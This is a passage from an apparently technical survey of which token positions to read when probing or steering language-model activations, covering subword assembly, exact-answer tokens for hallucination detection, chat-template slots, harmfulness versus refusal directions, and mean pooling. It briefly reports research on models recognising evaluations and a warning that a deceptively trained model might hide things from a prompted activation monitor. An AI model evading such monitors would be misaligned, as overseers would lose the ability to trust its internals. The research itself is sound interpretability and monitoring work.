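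Feucht and colleagues looked instead at what information the last piece loses. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to name, from one token's vector, that token and its neighbours. At the last tokens of names and multi-piece words, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, as if the model had overwritten "Star" and "Wars" with something that stands for the film. Other tokens showed no such drop. The effect is real but too irregular to reveal which words a model has assembled. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B from 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered were multi-piece words or names, but they recovered less than 2% of the multi-piece words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

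### What remains of the word in later layers

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used this readout on 25 models and six languages. They ran complete sentences through each model, took the vector at the last subword of a target word, and trained probes to predict the word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes for the base form started at 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy and got worse in deeper layers. In Turkish, where words take many endings, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection stayed at 0.9 or above through nearly all layers in English and was only slightly lower in Turkish.

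A control in the same study makes it less certain that early layers are the place to look for word meaning. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. For the base form, the probes did about as well on random labels as on real ones, so their success in early layers could come from recognising each spelling and memorising its label. It does not show that "walk" and "walked" share a direction. For inflection, accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 higher on real labels than on random ones. The comparison is also uneven, because the probes choose among far more base forms than inflections.

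### Names of several words

The last piece of "Mandelbrot" is "t" in some tokenizers, so it is not obvious how much of a long name that one position can hold. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the vector at the last token of a name in running text, inserted it into a new prompt with a single trained vector as the instruction, and had the model write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. This understates how many they identified, because an output of "New York City" counts as an error if the text had "NYC".

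Repeating the experiment with random three-token sequences in place of names gave a success rate of 9%, so the model evidently processes names differently from random sequences. A name's frequency in a large training corpus mattered more than its number of tokens. When the model was also given the original text, it reproduced 93% of names, against at most 19% of the random sequences. So even when the last token doesn't hold the full spelling, it usually holds enough for the model to find the name in that text.

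Morand and colleagues then averaged the vectors of all tokens in the name, using the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. The average was better for writing out the name. At the embedding layer, before any processing, it gave 51% exact matches against 33% for the last token alone, although the tokens sometimes came out in the wrong order, as when "ITALY" became "YALIT". But they also trained a linear map, on only 50 examples, to turn a landmark's vector into its country's vector. This map produced the right country for 74% of the test landmarks when it used last-token vectors, and averaging made it worse. The average seems to preserve more of the spelling, while the last token seems to preserve more of the model's information about the thing named. If so, the last token is the better choice for extracting a concept, though the evidence comes from one model and a few relations.

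The most serious evidence against relying on the last piece comes from Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas's *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (2026). They merged the pieces of every word into one vector partway through the model, ran the remaining layers on the shortened sequence, and checked whether the model could still name a word from its definition. They used only definitions for which the model had named the correct word before the merging. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first with the mean of the pieces as the merged vector and then with the last piece.

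| Model | Merged at 1% of depth | At 25% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 9 / 23 | 5 / 19 | 3 / 6 |
| Qwen-3B | 12 / 15 | 9 / 18 | 4 / 5 |
| Gemma-2B | 24 / 98 | 16 / 89 | 31 / 63 |
| Llama3-8B | 25 / 100 | 6 / 95 | 3 / 60 |

The losses at 1% of depth are expected, because the model has combined the pieces of hardly any words by then. The losses at 25% are harder to reconcile with the other studies. In Llama3-8B, 25% of depth is about layer 8, where the last piece should already represent the word, yet discarding the other pieces ruined the model's answers. Merging whole phrases instead of words also caused sharp losses when the task was to supply a synonym or a more general term.

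Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that researchers have trusted the final token too much. However, their experiment is more demanding than a readout, because it tests whether the model can work through all the remaining layers without every piece of every word except the last. The final token's vector may represent "harpsichord" well even if later tokens still take some of their information from "harp". The size of the effect also varies widely, and Qwen-3B lost only 18 points from the same merge at 25% of depth.

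The control experiments show that the damage has more than one cause. Merging random groups of tokens was 8 to 55 points worse than merging real words, so word boundaries matter. But copying the merged vector back into each position of the word, which preserved the length of the text, was worse still. These controls average over four ways of merging, so they don't explain why the last piece did so badly. The mean is probably the right choice for replacing a word's pieces with one vector inside a running model.

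### Reading the answer inside a reply

The same idea applies to a property of a statement when one of its words determines that property. Whether "Boston is in the US" is true depends on the last word, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe should read truth there, where the claim becomes complete, instead of assuming the model still represents it at the full stop. This may not matter much for short statements about cities, since Marks and Tegmark found the information at the full stop too, but in a long reply the deciding word can be much further from the end.

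Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let models give answers of any length, labelled each answer as correct or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the label from different token positions. They define the "exact answer" as the tokens whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct, and used another language model to find them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC on three of their ten datasets: general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), pronouns in sentences that invite gender stereotypes (Winobias), and mathematics.

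| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of reply | Last token of exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

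The probes worked better on the last token of the answer than on the first, as the evidence on word assembly would suggest, and about as well on the token just after the answer as on the last. They could already predict a good deal at the end of the question, before the reply began, presumably by detecting whether the model could answer it. The probes did not transfer well between types of task, so a direction found at the answers to trivia questions is not a general direction for truth.

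Reading the exact answer may work better partly because the last token is a poor place to read. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, point out that models often give the answer and then ramble, repeat themselves or contradict themselves. They moved the readout from the end of the reply to the end of its first sentence, which can be located without the correct answer or a second model. Detection improved on average for every method they tried. It improved much more for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which tended to keep writing until it reached the length limit, than for a Mistral model that stopped after a sentence. Rambling cannot fully explain Orgad and colleagues' result, though, because Mistral gained most from reading the exact answer in their TriviaQA experiment.

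In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question in 12 models, to find where the information at the answer comes from. The probe's prediction changed for some replies but hardly changed for others. For the second group, it also stayed stable when the model read the reply without the question. These replies were less often correct and tended to concern obscure people and places. A probe at the answer token may thus detect a mismatch between question and answer in some cases and, in others, only a property of the answer that tends to accompany mistakes.

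A token's position can confound vectors read at mentions of a concept. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in captions written by vision-language models, the position where an object first appears predicts whether the object is hallucinated about as well as established detectors based on internal signals do. The detectors' scores also correlated strongly with position. Anyone who reads vectors at mentions should therefore check how well the token's index alone predicts the label and, if possible, match positive and negative texts on where the word occurs.

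Some answers are not located at any single token. On exam questions that need several steps of reasoning, *DRIFT* (2026) evaluated a detector on the first 5% of the reply, then on larger shares up to the whole reply, and the AUROC rose steadily by 4.9 points in total. This suggests that evidence accumulates over the reply, although the detector was trained on complete replies, which put it at a disadvantage on short beginnings. Long texts with many factual claims contain several answers, each at a different position. For these texts, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels each name, date or other entity separately and trains a probe on all tokens, with ten times the weight on tokens inside an entity.

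### When the context comes too late

In "the bank of the river", the word that settles the meaning of "bank" comes after it. The vector at "bank" is therefore the same, at every layer, as in "the bank of England", so even a better probe cannot tell the two meanings apart from that vector. Similarly, in "the harpsichord in this painting is a fake", nothing in the first four words indicates that the harpsichord isn't real.

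The simplest remedy is to put the defining context before the word, as in "They moored the boat and sat down on the bank". If the sentence cannot change, a researcher can add a second sentence that repeats the word and read the vector at the repetition. Another option is to treat "bank of the river" as the name of the concept and read its last token, but that vector will also contain a lot about rivers in general.

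How much the earlier context affects the vector depends on the layer. Busigin and Pinter fitted their direction for successful assembly on words without any context, then applied it to words inside Wikipedia sentences. At layer 2 it worked almost as well on these, with an AUROC of 0.91. It worked much less well in deeper layers, because information from the rest of the sentence had reached the last piece. An early layer therefore gives a vector closer to a dictionary entry for "bank", which includes both senses. A vector that reflects the mention of the boat has to come from a deeper layer.

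Reading deeper has a cost, since the vector then also contains the mooring, the sitting down and whatever else came before. Averaging the same word over many sentences reduces this. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector in sentence $i$ is $u+c_i$, where $u$ belongs to the word and $c_i$ to its context. The average over $n$ sentences is

$$\bar h = u+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i .$$

If the contexts vary independently around zero, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so averaging over a hundred sentences reduces it to about a tenth of its original size. Averaging does not remove what the sentences have in common, so a harpsichord vector averaged over concert reviews will still include a component for concert halls.

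It helps to subtract a comparison word in the same sentences. If every sentence appears once with "harpsichord" and once with "accordion", the two versions have the same context before the word, and in this simplified model the $c_i$ cancel exactly in the mean difference. What remains is how harpsichords differ from accordions, which may be narrower than the concept the researcher had in mind. Several comparison words give a broader contrast. (None of them should stand at the very start of a text, where activations are abnormal for other reasons.)

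Averaging over sentences that use a word in different senses mixes those senses together. If 30 of 100 sentences containing "bank" are about rivers and 70 are about money, the average is $0.3\,u_{\text{river}}+0.7\,u_{\text{money}}$, which matches neither sense. The sentences need to be sorted by sense before averaging, and in each one the context that shows the sense has to come before the word.

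Li and Subramani did something similar for grammar. They computed the mean difference between the vectors of many words in one inflectional category and those in another, then added it to the vectors of individual words, for example to move "jumped" towards "jumping". In most of their models, adding it at moderate strength was enough to change the category that a probe assigned. They did not check whether the models' output changed, so this is evidence that averages over words and sentences can isolate a property, but not that the model uses the resulting direction.

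### Concepts that no word names

"My harpsichord sounds awful" is a complaint, but it doesn't contain the word "complaint". One could read "awful" instead, but that word is missing from many complaints and appears in many texts that aren't complaints. Averaging over the final subword of every word, which Agarwal's benchmark also includes, avoids having to choose a word but gives up on reading specifically where the concept is.

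A vector taken at the concept's name in a sentence such as "She made a complaint" represents complaints as a topic. A police report about a complaint would score high on it, and an angry letter that never uses the word might not. Similarly, a vector taken at the word "refusal" represents the topic of refusal, which is different from a model being about to refuse. The prompt contains no word for a disposition of this kind, so the researcher needs to take the vector at a position that every prompt has.

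## Reading a fixed slot in the prompt template

Chat templates provide several such positions, for instance the markers at positions 10 and 11 of the harpsichord prompt.

As with any shared ending, the token itself cannot make the vectors of two prompts differ. Both prompts start there from the same embedding, which cancels in the subtraction:

$$h^{\ell}(x)-h^{\ell}(x')=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\bigl(\Delta\mathrm{Attn}^{k}+\Delta\mathrm{FFN}^{k}\bigr).$$

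Here $\Delta$ is the difference between what a layer adds for prompt $x$ and what it adds for prompt $x'$. Every difference must originate in what attention brought in from earlier tokens. Text length can still have an effect, because if the complaints are longer than the neutral texts, the marker comes later and attention spreads over more tokens. The two sets should therefore have similar lengths.

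The other reason to use these positions is that the model is about to reply. In a chat model's training conversations, the same markers always appear shortly before a reply, so training would encourage the model to prepare the reply there. This reasoning doesn't apply to the end marker of a base model.

Reading the end of the template is now a common default. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reads there for signs that a model takes its situation for a test, using directions built from only 16 pairs of prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared several positions for predicting whether a model would write a particular marker in its output. The best position was just before the model began its reasoning, where the strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.609 for the same probe at the start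 of the reasoning. Both scores are modest, and on two of the four benchmarks the result before the reasoning was consistent with chance.

### Slots that researchers write

A researcher can also create a slot by ending the prompt with a question or an unfinished sentence, as Roth and colleagues did with "belongs to the following cluster". This lets the researcher decide what the model should work out at that point, instead of relying on chat markers whose purpose the model's developers chose.

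For reading concepts, the practice goes back to *Representation Engineering* (2023), which extracted both concepts, such as truthfulness and emotion, and "functions", processes such as lying and power-seeking. Its template, as given in the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), contains an instruction to consider the amount of some concept in a text, then the text, then an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of frustration is". The method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), takes the vector at "is", just before the model would state the amount. It subtracts such vectors from one another in pairs and takes the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, so it can find a direction without labels.

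Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested a version that uses labels, which they call prompted probing. They gave ChatGPT-4o a passage, asked a question such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the vector at the last token before the Yes or No. The other tasks were detecting harassment, negative film reviews and wrong answers to factual questions. For comparison, they trained probes on the last token of the same passages without any question.

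The question generally helped, especially when there were few labelled examples. The advantage also held up reasonably well on new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English passages and tested them on other languages, then did the same with different conversation formats. In all four comparisons, when a prompted and an unprompted probe had the same score on familiar texts, the prompted probe did at least as well on unfamiliar ones.

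They also compared two templates, one with the question both before and after the passage and one with the question only after it. The second template worked almost as well, even though a question at the end cannot affect the vectors of the passage before it. The passage vectors must already have contained most of what the probe needed, and the question made the model collect it in one place. The second template also needs less compute when a monitor checks many categories, because the model can process the passage once and then run only the short question for each category.

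When Tillman and Mossing ran LAT on GPT-4o with similar prompts, it did about as well as prompted probing in some cases with few labels, but it did not beat the model's own Yes or No answers. *Representation Engineering* had found that LAT did beat the model's own answers with Llama 2. Tillman and Mossing suggest that GPT-4o may be better than Llama 2 at answering the question.

The wording of a slot may matter little as long as it prompts the model for the same thing. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning on an arithmetic puzzle with three different cues, including "Final answer:" and "My current best answer is". Across 100 pieces of reasoning, the vectors from different cues had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but residual-stream vectors for unrelated texts can also be very similar. Stronger evidence is that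 a search procedure guided by these vectors reached 94.4% to 94.6% accuracy whichever cue it used. Roth and colleagues' two cluster prompts had very different scores, but they also differed in form and so prompted different continuations.

### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

Extracting the vector at the end of the template instead of at the user's last word can change which concept it reflects. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares these two positions in chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The whole instruction is in context at both positions, and only template tokens lie between them.

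Most harmful requests lead to a refusal and most harmless ones to an answer, so typical examples cannot show which of the two properties a vector reflects. Zhao and colleagues used typical examples only to compute reference points. At each layer and position, they averaged the vectors of refused harmful requests ($\mu_{\text{rh}}$) and of answered harmless ones ($\mu_{\text{ah}}$). They then scored each test vector $h$ by

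$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{rh}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{ah}}),$$

which is positive if $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. The test vectors came from requests on which the model had behaved wrongly, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

| Test requests | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | closer to refused harmful | closer to answered harmless |
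| Harmless but refused | closer to answered harmless | closer to refused harmful |

The vectors grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by how the model was about to respond at the end of the template. The grouping by harmfulness held across the layers of all three models. The grouping by response appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2.

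These are averages, and individual requests overlap. The harmful requests that the model answered resemble the refused ones in source and style, which might also explain why their vectors are close together. This explanation works less well for the refused harmless requests, which come from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. If the vectors at the end of the instruction reflected only alarming vocabulary, these requests should have fallen on the harmful side.

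The template's last token is therefore a risky place to detect harmful requests. A probe trained there on typical examples may learn to detect refusal instead of harmfulness. It would then miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to catch.

### Four neighbouring tokens and 512 concepts

Even inside the template, shifting by one token can have a large effect. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan compared four adjacent tokens of the Llama-3.1-8B template, using the same prompts and learning method.

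They asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half the prompts began with a prefix that evoked the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. All prompts ended in the same four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline.

At each layer, the experimenters took the vector at one of these tokens and learned a direction that separates prompts with the prefix from prompts without it. Their main method, the recursive feature machine, repeatedly fits a nonlinear predictor and finds the directions in the vectors that most affect its predictions. The strongest of these becomes the concept direction. They then added the concept directions to the model's vectors at nearly all layers and asked the steered model five questions per concept. GPT-4o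 judged whether each answer fitted the concept.

The table shows the percentage of successful answers. For each question, Davarmanesh and colleagues counted the best result over several steering strengths. This inflates all the percentages, but they applied the same rule to every token.

| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header-opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
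| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Header-closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Directions from the header-opening marker steered fears in 74.5% of cases, while directions from the next token did so in 9.3%. For moods, the header-opening marker was the worst of the four tokens, at 72.5%, and the header-closing marker reached 99%. No single token was best for all five concept groups.

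The learning method does not explain these gaps. With a plain mean difference, vectors read from the header-opening marker steered 72.5% of fears, while vectors from each of the other three tokens steered between 5.9% and 6.7%. Results also varied strongly with the token for linear regression, logistic regression and principal components.

### Letting attention choose the token

The last row of the table comes from a rule that chooses a token separately at each layer. Trying every combination is out of the question, since four tokens and 32 layers allow $4^{32}$ of them, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Davarmanesh and colleagues reasoned that a token which pays more attention to the prefix is likely to contain more of the concept. At layer $\ell$ they therefore take

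$$t_\ell=\arg\max_{t\in\mathcal T}\;\max_{p\in P_c}\;\sum_{j=1}^{P}A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of four tokens, $P_c$ the set of prompts with the prefix, and $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ the attention that token $t$ pays to the $j$-th of the $P$ prefix tokens in prompt $p$. For each of the four tokens, one adds up its attention to the prefix in every prompt and keeps the highest total. The token with the highest of these values supplies the vectors for that layer.

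The rule raised the average to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the header-closing marker, which earlier work on the same concepts had used throughout. Part of this gain reflects how poor that earlier choice was, since the header-opening marker alone gives 61.3%. The rule also beats the 73.5% obtained by using the best fixed token for each group of concepts, which nobody would know in advance. Almost all of that remaining difference comes from the experts group, where the rule gives 78.6% and the best fixed token gives 54.7%. Being able to change tokens between layers may have helped.

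The results also depend on the details of the rule. Averaging the attention over prompts instead of taking the maximum lowered the overall figure to 73.1%. Love of a place dropped from 77.9% to 52.7%, while personas improved from 62.7% to 68.3%. Another natural rule, choosing the token whose vector changes most when the prefix is present, did worse than attention.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then also used attention to set the labels. Normally every prompt with the prefix gets the label 1, even if the prefix hardly affects the chosen token. They replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the prefix in that prompt, and the average rose from 78.2% to 94.8%. This second step is less dependable. On Llama-3.1-70B it lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and with three times as much data it was only slightly better than ordinary labels (84.3% against 83.4%).

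Both steps require knowing which tokens express the concept. This is easy when the experimenter wrote the prefix. But if the text comes from elsewhere and its bureaucratic tone builds up over a page, there is no short span to measure attention to.

### Preferences at the turn boundary

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also compared neighbouring template tokens and found hardly any difference. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which is higher the more reliably the model prefers the task. They then presented tasks one at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from one vector. The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94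 for Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics absent from training.

Gilg and colleagues tested the marker that ends the user's turn, the token that names the assistant's role, and the newline before the reply. On Gemma, the best correlations at these three positions were within 0.01 of one another, and the average over the task's own tokens was visibly worse. On Qwen, where they did not test the average, the role token and the newline were slightly better than the end-of-turn marker.

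They conclude that the probes point in essentially the same direction at all of these positions, so choosing among them is a minor optimisation. The evidence for a shared direction is strongest across layers. From about layer 26 of Gemma onwards, probes trained at the same position but different layers have cosine similarities of at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 when the layers are adjacent.

Equal accuracy at two positions is weaker evidence of a shared direction, because different directions can predict equally well. Gilg and colleagues demonstrated this by removing the probe's direction from the vectors and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe was almost as accurate on familiar topics, but its accuracy collapsed on unfamiliar ones. The probe from the end of the user's turn also separated true answers from false ones at the end of the assistant's turn, which supports a shared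 direction.

### Why the neighbours agree in one study and differ in the other

Part of the answer is that the two studies measured different things. Gilg and colleagues compared the positions by prediction, while Davarmanesh and colleagues compared them by steering. A direction can do well on one test and badly on the other, and whether steering success is the right test of a readout is a separate question. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues' probe for Qwen predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946, but steering with it moved the model's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma on the same scale. A probe might have distinguished prompts with a fear prefix from those without one at all four Llama tokens, including those that were nearly useless for steering.

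The kind of concept probably matters as well. The unsuccessful answers that Davarmanesh and colleagues print tend to fit the broad theme of the concept but miss its specifics. Steering towards a fear of bacteria from the header-closing marker produced an answer about an endless nightmare with screams, while steering from the tokens chosen by attention produced one about tapeworms in contaminated water. For love of Copenhagen, the newline produced an answer about playing the lyre in moonlit gardens, and the tokens chosen by attention produced one about speaking fluent Danish. For a number theorist, steering from the word "assistant" produced an answer about black holes.

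In these examples the direction seems to contain the general attitude (fear, longing, scholarly enthusiasm) but not its object. Moods have no particular object, and directions from all four tokens steered them in at least 72.5% of cases. How much a model favours a task is also a single general quantity, and it affects almost any reply. Both results make sense if general attitudes are available throughout the end of the template while specific objects are available only at some tokens.

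This explanation is based on a few sample answers, but it is easy to check. If it is right, directions for different fears should be nearly parallel when taken from the header-closing marker and further apart when taken from the header-opening marker.

The training data may also contribute. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to graded utilities for 4,000 varied tasks, which favours a direction that works across subjects. Davarmanesh and colleagues contrasted prompts with and without one fixed prefix, so their direction can include anything the prefix changes, and may capture different parts of that change at each of the four tokens.

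### The text or the planned reply

A vector taken just before the reply may reflect what the model is about to write more than what the user wrote. This is useful for extracting a disposition but a problem for extracting a property of the text. Several results suggest that it happens. Zhao and colleagues' vectors from the end of the template tracked refusal even when it conflicted with harmfulness. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found the upcoming word "true" in vectors from the end of their prompt.

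Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma prompts that asked it to say a true or a false statement, and applied the preference probe at the end of the user's turn. True statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt began by describing the model as a compulsive liar, the same true statements scored 1.84 standard deviations lower than the false ones. A researcher who had interpreted the probe as a truth direction would have found it reversed by the change of persona.

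In prompts that offered two tasks, Gilg and colleagues also copied the end-of-turn vector from one prompt into another. When the second prompt contained the same tasks in the opposite order, the copied vector reversed Gemma's choice about 84% of the time in the set they used for this comparison. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still changed in about 31% of cases. The vector came from a prompt without those tasks, so it could not have encoded a preference between them. It seems to have included something closer to "take the second one", a plan for the reply that does not depend on the tasks' content.

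However, a planned reply cannot explain everything at these positions. Gilg and colleagues wrote complete replies to harmful and harmless requests and applied the probe at the marker after the reply, when nothing remained to plan for that turn. Under Gemma's normal persona, the probe scored the harmful exchanges 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but under an evil persona it scored them 1.15 higher. A probe trained on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which mainly represent a text's topic, still scored the harmful exchanges lower under the evil persona. The vector at the marker therefore seems to reflect an evaluation that depends on the persona. The scores reversed only in Gemma and only at this marker. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn in both models, the evil persona just narrowed the gap.

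The written slots allow a more direct test, because the planned reply is a Yes or a No. If the vector contained only that reply, no probe could do better than the answer itself. Tillman and Mossing computed an AUROC for the answer from how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". Their probes did better when given enough labelled examples, and by a wide margin at detecting wrong answers to factual questions. A classifier given both the probe's score and the model's answer did not substantially outperform the better of the two.

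The slot contains more than the answer, but that extra information may not be the concept. For example, some subjects are harder than others, so a probe could predict wrong answers partly from the subject of the question. A written slot also reveals to the model what the monitor is looking for. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model trained into deceptive habits might take such a question as a cue to hide something. Probing the original text without adding a question avoids giving the model that cue.

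When the text itself is the target, the safest course is to include examples in which the concept and the reply come apart, as Zhao and colleagues did. Suppose the concept is complaint and the usual reply is sympathy. A request to translate "My harpsichord sounds awful" into French contains a complaint but calls for a translation. "My dog died this morning" calls for sympathy but isn't a complaint. With texts of all four kinds, one can compare complaints and other texts separately for each type of reply and average the two differences:

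$$v=\tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_{+,\text{symp}}-\mu_{-,\text{symp}})+(\mu_{+,\text{other}}-\mu_{-,\text{other}})\bigr].$$

Here $\mu_{+,\text{symp}}$ is the average vector for complaints that lead to sympathy, $\mu_{-,\text{symp}}$ is the average for other texts that lead to sympathy, and so on. The two averages within each pair of round brackets share the same type of reply, so its contribution cancels if the contributions of content and reply add up in the vector. Comparing sympathetic with other replies, separately for complaints and for other texts, gives the direction for the disposition instead.

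## Averaging over tokens

A bureaucratic tone is a property of a whole text rather than any single word, and it doesn't depend on what the model is about to reply. With mean pooling, the researcher doesn't have to pick one position to represent the tone. The method assumes that a property spread over a text leaves a trace at many positions. Averaging keeps what these positions have in common, while details specific to each token, such as its identity or the grammar around it, tend to cancel out.

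### How noise cancels

Suppose the projection of the token vector at position $t$ onto the concept direction is $s+n_t$, where $s$ is a signal shared by all tokens and $n_t$ is noise specific to that position. Averaging over $T$ tokens leaves the signal unchanged. If the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their sum has variance $T\sigma^2$, so the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt T$. Averaging a word's vector over many sentences reduces noise in the same way.

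Neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, because they draw on nearly the same context. If every pair of noise terms has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1T+\left(1-\frac1T\right)\rho\right].$$

With $\rho=0.1$, averaging 100 tokens reduces the noise to only a third of its original size instead of a tenth, and averaging more tokens would barely reduce it further. The average also keeps anything else the tokens share, such as topic and language, at full strength. The calculation assumes that the noise is about the same size at every position, which can fail badly for special tokens such as the start token.

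### How a signal gets diluted

If only $k$ of the $T$ tokens carry the signal, its size in the average falls to $ks/T$, while the noise is still $\sigma/\sqrt T$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

$$\frac{ks/T}{\sigma/\sqrt T}=\frac{k}{\sqrt T}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}.$$

A single token that carries the signal has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s/\sigma$. If the noise is independent across tokens, the average is therefore better only if $k$ is larger than $\sqrt T$. The table shows this for a text of 100 tokens with $s=\sigma=1$.

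| Tokens with the signal | Signal in the average | Noise in the average | Ratio | Ratio at one token with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 |

In "My harpsichord sounds awful.", only "awful" and the full stop, two of the seven message tokens, can reflect the complaint. Two is less than $\sqrt7\approx2.6$, so reading either token would be somewhat better than averaging. In a page-long letter of complaint, averaging would probably be better. The comparison is biased towards the single token because it assumes the researcher knows which one to read.

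Dilution harms detection more than it harms finding a direction. If every positive text has the signal at a tenth of its tokens, the mean difference is a tenth as long but points the same way, and the researcher can rescale it. Noise in the mean difference also shrinks as the number of texts grows. A detector applied to one new page has only that page's tokens, so it cannot reduce noise by averaging over more texts.

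### Averaging what the model writes

The most direct evidence that averaging can beat any single position comes from text that a model generates itself. In their comparison of captions with images, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each of 1,024 Wikipedia captions. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and they scored the final-layer vectors with the corrected CKA.

Before the vectors were compared, each coordinate was capped at the 95th percentile of absolute values and every vector was scaled to length one. The cap limits the influence of massive activations, so the results may not hold for averages of raw vectors.

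The average over all generated tokens scored 0.410. The best single position scored 0.291, even though Wang and colleagues gave it an advantage by using the scores to pick it. Weights derived from attention did about as well as the best position, at 0.293, and max pooling of each coordinate reached 0.351. Five repetitions with different random choices of words gave nearly identical curves. The average also scored highest with other language models, other vision models, and a measure that only checks whether each caption has the same nearest neighbours as its image.

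The alignment score at each position varied with what the model was writing. Its replies typically began with a generic preamble, then repeated the prompt, recalled facts about the subject and finally described the scene. Alignment tended to rise as the text became more specific, but it could also jump at words with no content of their own. When Wang and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode and put "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer, alignment spiked during that phrase, before any description of the scene. Averaging over only the descriptive words would have excluded this spike.

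Averaging over the prompt tokens did not help in the same way. The average scored 0.184, about the same as the best tokens near the end of the prompt. The causal mask explains much of this, because it prevents a token's vector from reflecting anything that comes later. In the caption "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down", the vector at "station" cannot reflect the closure. All 128 generated tokens come after the caption, so their vectors can reflect all of it.

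The gap between 0.410 and 0.184 has other causes too. Qwen3 wrote that Poolbeg is a power station in Dublin, so its reply contained information that the caption only implied. Both scores also come from the final layer, which favours the reply because generated tokens matched the images best in late layers and prompt tokens in intermediate ones. Comparing each group at its best layer would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap.

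Averaging over the prompt did a little better in another test by Wang and colleagues. For each caption, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its image. The overlap was 12.1% for the average over the reply, 7.8% for the average over the caption, 6.2% for the caption's last token and 2.9% for the last generated token. The last figure is low for a token that can attend to everything before it, but that token was just the 128th, and the reply often stopped there in mid-sentence.

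### Complementary content or less noise

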